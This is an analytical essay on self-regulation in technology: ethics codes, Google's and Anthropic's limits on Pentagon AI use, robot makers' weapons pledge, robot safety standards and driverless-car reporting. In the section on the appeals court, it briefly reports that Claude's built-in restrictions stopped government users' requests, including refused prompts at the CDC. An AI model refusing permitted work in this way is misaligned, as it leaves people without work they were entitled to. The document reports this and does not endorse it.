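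That is plausible, because a story shows what happened to the people involved. But the researchers did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways. Students who recognised the case also knew how it had ended, and therefore which answer looked bad. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned it, although many more must have heard of such a famous scandal, so the question probably failed to identify everyone who knew. A better test would give half the participants the story and the rest an unrelated one, then present a dilemma that resembled neither.

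### Evidence from other companies

Researchers in business ethics have studied codes for much longer, mostly those that companies write for their own staff. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) found 79 studies of whether such codes work. About 35% of the studies found that they did, 16% found a weak benefit, 33% found no significant relationship, 14% had mixed results, and one study found that codes could do harm.

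Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measured success. Managers surveyed about their own company's code tend to answer favourably; in one 1980 survey, 91% were satisfied with it. Experiments on students tend to produce less favourable results, perhaps because many test people immediately after they read a code, which only crudely imitates how a code might influence someone over years at a company. The ACM experiment has the same weakness, and it was modelled on a 1998 study of business students that had found no significant effect.

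Few studies looked at what people actually did. One compared 485 American manufacturers and found that those with codes faced slightly fewer civil actions from federal regulators, but the difference was not significant. Another found that damage to company vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had fallen by 25% six months after the airport introduced a code, but a before-and-after comparison at one company cannot rule out other causes. Kaptein co-wrote the Schiphol study and had helped more than 40 companies develop codes as a director at the consultancy KPMG.

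Counting studies for and against can mislead, because a small study will often miss a modest effect. A meta-analysis avoids this by pooling the results. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) used this method and found that codes had a positive and significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management. This evidence that codes can work is stronger than any single experiment's evidence that they cannot. It is less clear how much of the benefit would remain without enforcement.

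Several studies suggest that a code has little effect by itself. Kaptein and Schwartz describe a 1987 experiment in which students working through a manager's in-tray followed a code only if it came with sanctions. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) examined a code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers built it into the organisation. Together with the existence of a code, these factors accounted for 32% of the variation in unethical behaviour that people observed at work. The existence of a code accounted for very little by itself, and in some circumstances codes were counterproductive. The 2011 results are correlations, so well-run companies may have both better behaviour and more active managers.

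A manager's influence can also outweigh a code. In a 1982 experiment, participants imagined that their boss had made a serious error in a report, showing a large profit where there was none, and wanted them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Some were told that the company's code promised amnesty to anyone who reported this to the boss's superior. Their decisions differed from the others' by only 3%. Kaptein and Schwartz object that this shows only that the boss had more influence than the code. But a code is supposed to help employees when a boss pressures them to do something wrong, as happened to the engineers at Volkswagen.

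### Why medicine's codes have more force

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the ACM experiment and on interviews at software companies. It concludes that some companies disregard professional ethics and that developers still lack tools for applying ethical principles to their work.

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, many of them resembling the principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, published that year, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the broader argument that AI lacks what makes those principles work in medicine. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, while an AI developer's duty to an employer can conflict with the interests of users. Medicine also has a long history of professional norms, tested methods for putting principles into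 practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold doctors to account.

A programmer whom ACM expels can keep working, whereas a doctor who loses their licence has to stop practising. Licensing would make it possible to bar programmers from practising too, but it would also shut out many self-taught people and be hard to apply to software written abroad. Employers already have much of the power needed to enforce the code, since they decide whom to promote and dismiss. Under the ACM code, leaders should adopt policies that reflect its principles and act when someone violates them. If the research on business codes is right, this provision matters more than whether each programmer has read the code, but ACM has no way to make a company comply with it.

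## Promises not to build weapons: Google and the robot makers

Thousands of employees who object to a project are harder to ignore than one. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google said it would let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out making weapons. Four years later, six robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots.

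Google and the robot makers sell technology that has many uses, and their customers decide what to do with it. This makes a ban on weapons harder to check. Such a ban ought otherwise to be easier to check than a duty to "avoid harm", because most people can recognize a weapon.

### The list Google published in 2018

In June 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, set out seven objectives for AI and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

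The list may not have ruled out Project Maven. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage is meant to recognise objects, even if a commander then uses the results to choose a target, and Google had maintained that its work on Maven was for non-offensive uses. The staff had objected to any help with drone warfare, but the promise they got was narrower.

Even so, the list seems to have affected at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, and many observers expected Amazon to win, so the chance it gave up was probably worth much less than $10 billion.

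Google's own staff decided whether a project complied with the promise. In March 2019 the company announced an outside advisory council on AI with eight members. The council could not block anything, so it probably would not have constrained Google much. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. The employees who had won the promise thereby helped to end an early attempt at outside advice on it. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

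In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google could take the work and keep its promise because renting out computers is not making weapons, but outsiders could not see what the armed forces ran on those computers.

### After the list

Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI unit Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave the reasons in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google instead promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

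This is a reasonable argument for helping a democracy defend itself, and many people who dislike weapons would accept it. It is a weaker argument for dropping the promise about surveillance, which had ruled out only surveillance that violated international norms. Google publicly withdrew its promise rather than breaking it, and it needed nobody's agreement to do so.

The direct income from military AI does not seem large enough to explain the change. Later in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI developers, including Google. Google's parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. Google may have cared more about its standing with the government, or about larger contracts to come. Its military work has grown. According to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, Google's Gemini models power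 GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, which had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December.

In late April 2026 Google also agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026). Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, quotes contract wording under which the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. A marketing firm is a weak source for a military contract, but Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, also wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that Google "affirms it can't veto usage".

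"Should not" is weaker than "may not", and the Pentagon would decide how much oversight is appropriate. The contract's wording also resembles the department's existing policy on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Google's contract may therefore add little to rules the Pentagon already set for itself and can change.

Staff protested again, and more than 600 signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse the deal. They argued that the only way to guarantee that Google avoided such harms was "to reject any classified workloads". That rule is much stricter than the one Google adopted in 2018, but Google itself could tell whether it was complying. DeepMind workers in Britain began campaigning for a union, which Nolan describes as potentially the first at a frontier AI lab. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*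 that a Google director quit over the contracts in June, and Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to.

This time Google kept the contract. The two protests are not strictly comparable, but the 2026 letter attracted far fewer signatures than the Maven petition. Fortune reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, so engineers who objected also had fewer rivals they could move to.

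*Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how Turner, who writes online as turntrout, tried to change the deal from inside the company. Turner drafted 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight mechanisms, including a review body that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, might lead. Hassabis told Turner to send the proposal to two senior policy staff, who by Turner's account did nothing with it before Google signed. The account is Turner's alone, and Turner resigned in protest, but it suggests that Google had a more restrictive contract to consider and chose not to pursue it.

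Turner also pointed to an older pledge, signed in 2018 by Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind, to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. That pledge still applies even though Google deleted the list from its principles. Dean has since left Google, which Turner welcomed as honouring the pledge, whatever the reason for leaving. Whether DeepMind has broken the pledge depends on how the Pentagon uses Gemini on networks that outsiders cannot see, and on whether supplying a general-purpose model counts as support.

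### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic refused the terms that Google accepted. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from one of two lawsuits the company brought. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 those terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting a machine kill without a person's approval. These limits are separate from the company's safety framework.

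The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the Pentagon's prompts, so it was no better able than Google to know what the military did with its model. The difference was that Anthropic's contract clearly prohibited two uses, and an official who ordered either would have broken it.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A sufficiently reliable model would remove the first objection, but the second would hold however good the model became, at least until the law addressed such surveillance.

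Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. Otherwise, he warned, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide Claude on those terms.

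The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei and had written the memo justifying the label, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

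Keeping the two limits was far more expensive than keeping any other promise described so far. Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, and over a hundred business customers told it they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had reason to estimate its losses generously because it was suing over them, and the court suspended the measures before they took full effect.

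Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

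In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but it could not impose sweeping penalties on a critic. In his memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the government offered nothing to rebut this.

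The majority in Washington found "ample support" for the label, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in a continuing operation overseas. Lin had considered what seem to be some of the same events and thought them minor. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

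The courts also disagreed about what the government was punishing. In its April order, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit said Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the label, which would mean the company was punished for keeping its promise. Lin found that the government had not shown it would have taken the same measures over the contract terms alone, without Anthropic's public criticism. If Lin is right, the company was punished for defending its promise in public, and it is hard for anyone else to rely on a promise that a company may keep only if it stays silent.

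The best argument for the government is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, argues that a company can decline the military's business but should not become embedded in its systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious objection to letting companies set military policy, but it is less persuasive as a defence of what the government did, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Ending the contract would have removed the supposed veto without barring every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

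A week after the California ruling, Michael said the label still stood, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The label under the 2018 law bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, and the September ruling left it in place. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

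Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI. Hegseth had told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks. A developer's limits on its own sales have little effect on what a customer can do when competitors will sell the same thing without those limits.

### Six robot makers and a letter

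In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming robots. Boston Dynamics told Robotics 24/7 that the companies were responding to social media videos of people adding weapons to robots they had bought. The companies had already been discussing the problem. Scott's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* describes about a year of work on it at Open Robotics, which maintains widely used free software for robots.

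The full text, which Axios printed, contains promises of different strengths. The companies promise not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that enables them, and not to support others in doing so. "When possible", they will carefully review what customers intend to do with the robots, and they will "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk. They say they do not object to the "existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

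The first promise is easy to understand, and outsiders could check most of it by looking at what the companies sell. The others would be hard to break, since a company can always argue that a review was not possible or that it is still exploring. The sentence about governments resembles the exception for national security in the EPSRC's principles but is narrower. It covers existing technologies, so on the most natural reading, a signatory that put a gun on a new robot dog for an army would break its promise.

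The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *Robotics industry takes a stand*, welcomed the letter but pointed out that it covers only one class of robot. Signatories can still build other machines for armies or the police, and their general-purpose robots can accompany soldiers on reconnaissance. Boston Dynamics openly supports some public safety work, including inspecting suspicious packages and unexploded bombs, according to Robotics and Automation News (2022).

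The letter also does not bind a signatory's parent or sister companies, so a parent company that wants to sell armed robots can give the work to a different subsidiary. Boston Dynamics belongs to the South Korean group Hyundai, and another Hyundai company, Hyundai Rotem, was developing a legged robot that would carry weapons for counter-terrorism missions. Stop Killer Robots quotes Hyundai Rotem as saying that another of its military robots, which combines legs and wheels, is "based on Spot", Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. That doesn't show that Boston Dynamics broke its promise, since the company may have had no say in the design and the robot based on Spot is not the one described as armed.

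Most of the signatories probably gave up little by making the promise. They sell mainly to factories, warehouses, inspectors and researchers, and they hope one day to sell robots for the home. In the letter they worried that armed robots would harm public trust in the technology. A family is unlikely to want a robot it has seen firing a machine gun on the news, so the companies had a commercial reason to keep their word even if nobody checked.

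### Robots with guns

Companies that did not sign have continued to supply the military. Arms makers have fitted guns to four-legged robots made by Ghost Robotics, an American company. Jiren Parikh, then its chief executive, said the company would not tell government customers how to use its robots, but would sell them only to the United States and allied governments. Less than two months after the letter, Michigan Tech noted a video in which a drone delivered a robot dog with a machine gun on its back, made by a Chinese company.

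Some of the armed robots seem to have come from Unitree, a signatory. In autumn 2023 US Marines in California tested a four-legged robot, apparently a Unitree Go1, carrying a rocket launcher. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers using robot dogs with rifles during a joint exercise with Cambodia. Those robots also looked like Unitree's, and the company responded that it did not sell to the military.

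Unitree's reply may be true. Its smaller robots cost a few thousand dollars and are sold through online shops and resellers, so an army could buy them without the company knowing. The US Marines presumably did not need Unitree's help to attach a launcher to one. An armed Unitree robot is therefore weak evidence that Unitree armed it or knowingly supported anyone who did. It also suggests, more strongly, that reviewing customers "when possible" achieves little for a cheap product with many sellers. Outsiders would need the company's sales records to find out more, and the letter gives nobody a right to see them.

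Boston Dynamics has more control over its customers because its robots are expensive and it sells fewer of them. Its terms of sale forbid using Spot to harm or intimidate people. In 2021, before the letter, an art collective mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let people on the internet fire it, and Boston Dynamics condemned the stunt. A manufacturer can refuse to repair or update a robot if its owner breaks such terms. That would matter to a business that depends on the robot, but perhaps not to someone who wants to use it once.

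Open Robotics has the least control, because anyone can download and modify its software without asking. The US Army has sponsored a military version. The organisation can decline to help with a weapon, but it cannot review users who never contact it.

Technical features might stop buyers from arming robots where contracts cannot, but they have limits too. A robot can measure the weight on its back, but a rifle may weigh no more than a camera and a battery. A manufacturer could also build in a way to disable a robot remotely if someone armed it, but few armies would buy a machine with such a switch. In its memo against Anthropic, the Pentagon treated the mere possibility that a supplier could turn off its product during a war as a threat to national security.

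## Safety standards for industrial and humanoid robots

Factories have depended for decades on switches that cut a robot's power. The rules for these switches come largely from consensus standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The main standard for factories is ISO 10218. Unlike BS 8611, the British guide to robot ethics, it contains requirements that an engineer can test a machine against.

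### How a committee writes a rule

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A working group of experts drafts a standard, and a technical committee studies it. Once the committee reaches consensus, the national bodies vote on the draft. ISO (2026) requires approval from at least 75% of those voting, and the final draft must then pass a second vote on the same terms.

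Novanta, which supplies parts to robot makers, belongs to the working group on robots that balance. Its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes multi-day meetings where manufacturers, safety engineers and other technical experts debate the draft standard in detail. Smaller groups work on unresolved questions between meetings. Companies with a stake in the result can most easily spare an engineer for that long.

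The latest revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report, and replaced an edition from 2011. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains that the first part is for manufacturers and the second for integrators, the firms that install robots in a workplace. The changes ANSI lists include clearer rules for the control systems that keep people safe, a test of the maximum force that some robots can exert, and cybersecurity requirements. The revision also incorporates the rules from ISO/TS 15066, a formerly separate document on collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence. Integrators now have to judge the whole application and not just the robot, because even an arm that moves gently is dangerous when it holds a knife.

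### How hard a robot may hit someone

ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, sets limits for contact with different parts of the body, based mainly on when people begin to feel pain. A robot may press on someone's chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object. In a brief impact, the limit is 280 newtons. The specification permits no impact force on the head.

An engineer can turn the force limit into a speed limit by treating the person's body as a spring:

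v = F / √(μk)

Here v is the highest permitted speed, F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. μ combines the masses of the person and the robot, and 1/μ is the sum of 1 divided by each mass. In this formula, the robot's mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load.

For example, an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load counts as 15 kg. The specification treats the chest as a 40 kg mass with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. That makes μ about 10.9 kg and the highest speed 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 metres per second, which is less than half of walking pace. The engineer would also have to check the pressure, because a sharp edge can hurt someone at a low force.

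Staying within the force limit slows the factory's work. An owner who wants the arm to move faster can make it lighter, pad it, add sensors that slow it when someone approaches, or put it back behind a fence. An inspector can easily check whether the robot exceeds the limit by using a force gauge.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The United States and Canada had adopted the earlier edition of ISO 10218 as national standards, but adoption did not make it compulsory. American regulators have no specific rules for robots, so they rely on an employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards. A published standard helps to prove that the industry recognised a hazard. In 2025 the maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550, a modest sum for a large manufacturer.

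Customers can apply more pressure. A car maker can write the standard into a purchase contract, so a supplier that falls short risks losing the sale or facing a claim for damages. An insurer can make compliance a condition of cover. If a robot injures someone, the victim's lawyer can ask why the company ignored published advice. In each case, someone outside the manufacturer has money at stake and can hire an engineer to test the machine. Nobody had a comparable role under the robot makers' pledge against weapons.

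A manufacturer must meet broad safety requirements before selling a machine in the EU. A machine that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A standard counts as harmonised only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. Manufacturers may prove safety in other ways, but following a harmonised standard is usually easier.

On 20 January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will replace the directive that has governed this system since 2006. It adds requirements for autonomous mobile machines and for protecting safety-related software from tampering. It also limits self-certification. If a machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping, an outside body must assess it, even if the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard. This could matter a great deal for humanoids,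 but a company might avoid the outside assessment by using learned software to move the robot and conventional software to stop it.

### When switching off is the hazard

An ordinary industrial arm has a fixed base, and brakes hold it in place when the power fails. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person it was about to hit.

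Suppose a 60 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres. The fall releases about 470 joules, about 300 times the 1.6 joules that correspond to the chest limit in the earlier example, though only part of the fall's energy would go into a person underneath. A safer stop would keep the motors running until the robot had knelt or sat down, but it would rely on the same motors and software that may have just failed. Without such a stop, the factory has to keep people out of the robot's reach, including the area where it might fall.

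A study group convened by the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards were unsuited to humanoids because they were written for fixed or stable machines. The group had more than 60 members and met for over a year, according to The Robot Report. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, published by BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots excludes factories.

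The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that balance on legs or wheels in workplaces closed to the public. Work began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years, until mid-2028. In June 2026 ISO listed the standard as a committee draft under consultation, with both votes by national bodies still to come. A second part, on installing the robots, will follow.

| Standard | Robots covered | Main gaps | Position |
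|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Balance and movement around a site; places open to the public | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Homes; robots that a person steers throughout | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Factories and medicine | Final draft of revision, June 2026 |

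### From factories to homes

Agility's plan to start in controlled workplaces is cautious, and it fits ISO's order of work, which also puts workplaces first. A factory can train its staff and mark off an area around the robot, but a family can't train a toddler or count on one to stay out of a marked area.

Other companies are less patient. Figure AI, a Californian start-up, had about 740 humanoids operating by the end of June 2026, and its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in May that it would soon lease them to households for around $600 a month. The company presents the soft materials and protected battery of its current model, the Figure 03, as safety features. Softer and lighter robots hit people less hard, as the formula shows, but they can still spill boiling water on someone or fall down the stairs.

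ISO 13482, the standard that would apply to robots in a home, dates from 2014, and ISO was close to approving a revision in June. The technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the revision covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods or means of enforcement, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). The enforcement complaint is a little unfair, since ISO can't enforce any of its standards, but the lack of limits is more serious. Without a number to test against, a manufacturer largely decides what is safe enough through its own risk assessment, which a family buying a robot can't check.

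### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, a safety engineer who had worked at Amazon, formally joined Figure in October 2024 and became its head of product safety. The company fired him on 2 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported that he sued in federal court in California on 21 November, claiming that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns.

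Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found "no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting systems, or risk-assessment processes for the robots". Adcock and the chief engineer approved his plan to fix this but, he says, told him they disliked written product requirements. That would make any safety standard hard to apply, because nobody can test a machine against unwritten requirements.

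In July 2025 Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02, an earlier model. He alleges that it struck with twenty times the force at which people feel pain, and by his calculation more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. If he is right, letting it move that way beside a person would have violated the contact limits for collaborative robots. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash.

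According to the complaint, Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance. A blog post on the case, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, adds that the company allegedly showed investors a detailed safety plan and scaled it back after they had invested. If that happened, the investors were like a customer who relies on a standard without testing the product.

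A spokesperson for Figure told CNBC that the company had "terminated" Gruendel "for poor performance" and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says the company told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. He also says it gave him a $10,000 raise and praised his work about a month before firing him. That would be some evidence against the company's explanation, though managers do sometimes change their minds about an employee. Figure could cite a June 2025 post in which Gruendel praised its "rigorous adherence to relevant consensus standards", but that passage was about the robot's battery.

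The case was still pending in March 2026, according to AllMind's *Meet Figure AI*, a summary of a CNBC report. Figure has since moved on to newer models. In September it melted down most of its Figure 02s to protect hardware details, so few remain for repeating the impact tests.

*Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), an article by the French law firm DDG, discusses the protections that California gives employees who report dangers. These protections matter for voluntary standards because a company has no duty to announce that it has abandoned one, and outsiders may learn of it only from an employee who risks being fired for speaking up. However, one of the main Californian laws covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, and ignoring a voluntary standard is not in itself illegal.

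### What the injury records show

In January 1979 a robotic vehicle in a storage system at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand. He was the first person known to have been killed by a robot. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 such deaths. Most involved stationary robots, and in 78% of cases the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Layne searched death records for keywords, which could have missed some cases.

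Less severe injuries are harder to count. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in severe-injury reports filed with American regulators from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs.

Robots also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, compared American regions with different numbers of robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. This substantial benefit comes from using robots rather than from safety standards.

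None of these studies isolates the effect of standards. Fewer than two recorded deaths a year is consistent with effective standards, but fences and better sensors might have produced the same result without them. Researchers could compare countries that adopted the same standard at different times, if they knew how many people worked near robots and for how long. Few seem to be working on such questions. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concerned physical safety, with less attention to standards. The older injury records are also a poor guide to humanoids because hardly any workplace used them at the time.

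### Too late, and written by the industry

Standards are arguably the best form of self-regulation robot makers have. They can set force limits in newtons, which ethics codes leave to a company's conscience, and no company can rewrite a standard alone. But much of a standard's influence comes from buyers, courts and European law. When the buyer cannot test the product and the law is vague, as with a humanoid robot in an American home, a standard constrains the maker little more than a pledge does.

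Standards for humanoids are arriving late, as critics complain. According to BSI's proposal, balancing robots were already at work when nobody had begun a standard for them. ISO 25785-1 is due in mid-2028, when Figure will be well into its plan to ship more than 100,000 robots in four years. Some delay is useful, because a committee may choose the wrong tests if it writes them before anyone knows how the machines fail. Meanwhile, manufacturers could keep people away from the robots, which doesn't require a new standard.

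The other objection, that companies write the rules that bind them, is harder to judge. Manufacturers know best how their machines fail, and the 75% vote makes it difficult for one of them to dictate a standard. But they share an interest in rules they can all afford, and the people a robot might injure seldom have the time or money to attend standards meetings. ISO also sells its standards, so workers may have to pay to read them.

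China plans to make some of its rules compulsory. In August its industry ministry proposed at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, with more than 200 companies helping to apply them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine compulsory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. The ethics standard, described in Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), would require humanoids to keep reminding users that they are robots, carry a unique code that nobody can alter, and get a user's consent before intimate physical contact. It would also bar manufacturers from designing them to make people emotionally dependent.

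Several of these ideas resemble the EPSRC's 2010 principles. China could make them binding, but the ministry is still consulting on whether to draft the standards. By July, Chinese companies had already developed more than 400 humanoid robot models.

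## Driverless cars: voluntary safety reports and compulsory crash reports

The public knows more about the safety of driverless cars than about the safety of any other robot, largely because the US government requires companies to report crashes. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, invited developers to publish assessments of their own safety, and in 2021 it ordered them to report crashes. Many companies received both the invitation and the order, so their responses allow an unusually direct comparison of voluntary and compulsory reporting.

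Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but set no minimum for how well a computer must drive.

### Safety reports that nobody had to file

NHTSA's 2017 guidance listed 12 areas of safety, including how a car detects hazards, where it can drive itself, how its makers protect it from hackers and what it does after a crash. A company could explain its approach to each area in a public document called a voluntary safety self-assessment. NHTSA did not require a particular format, and its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* only suggested the kind of summary information a company might provide.

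Companies were slow to publish safety self-assessments. In 2017 the campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained in *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that only Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had published one. Honda told the group that it had "no plan to submit a self-assessment in the near future". By early 2019, 12 organisations had published one, according to NHTSA. The agency's index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, now lists 26 companies and another nine whose links no longer work. It still includes Apple, which abandoned its car project in 2024, but not Tesla.

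Reviewers were unimpressed with the voluntary safety reports. Consumer Watchdog thought Waymo's resembled marketing. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. After investigating, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2019 that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and evaluate them. NHTSA has done neither, and it warns that listing a report in the index is not an endorsement.

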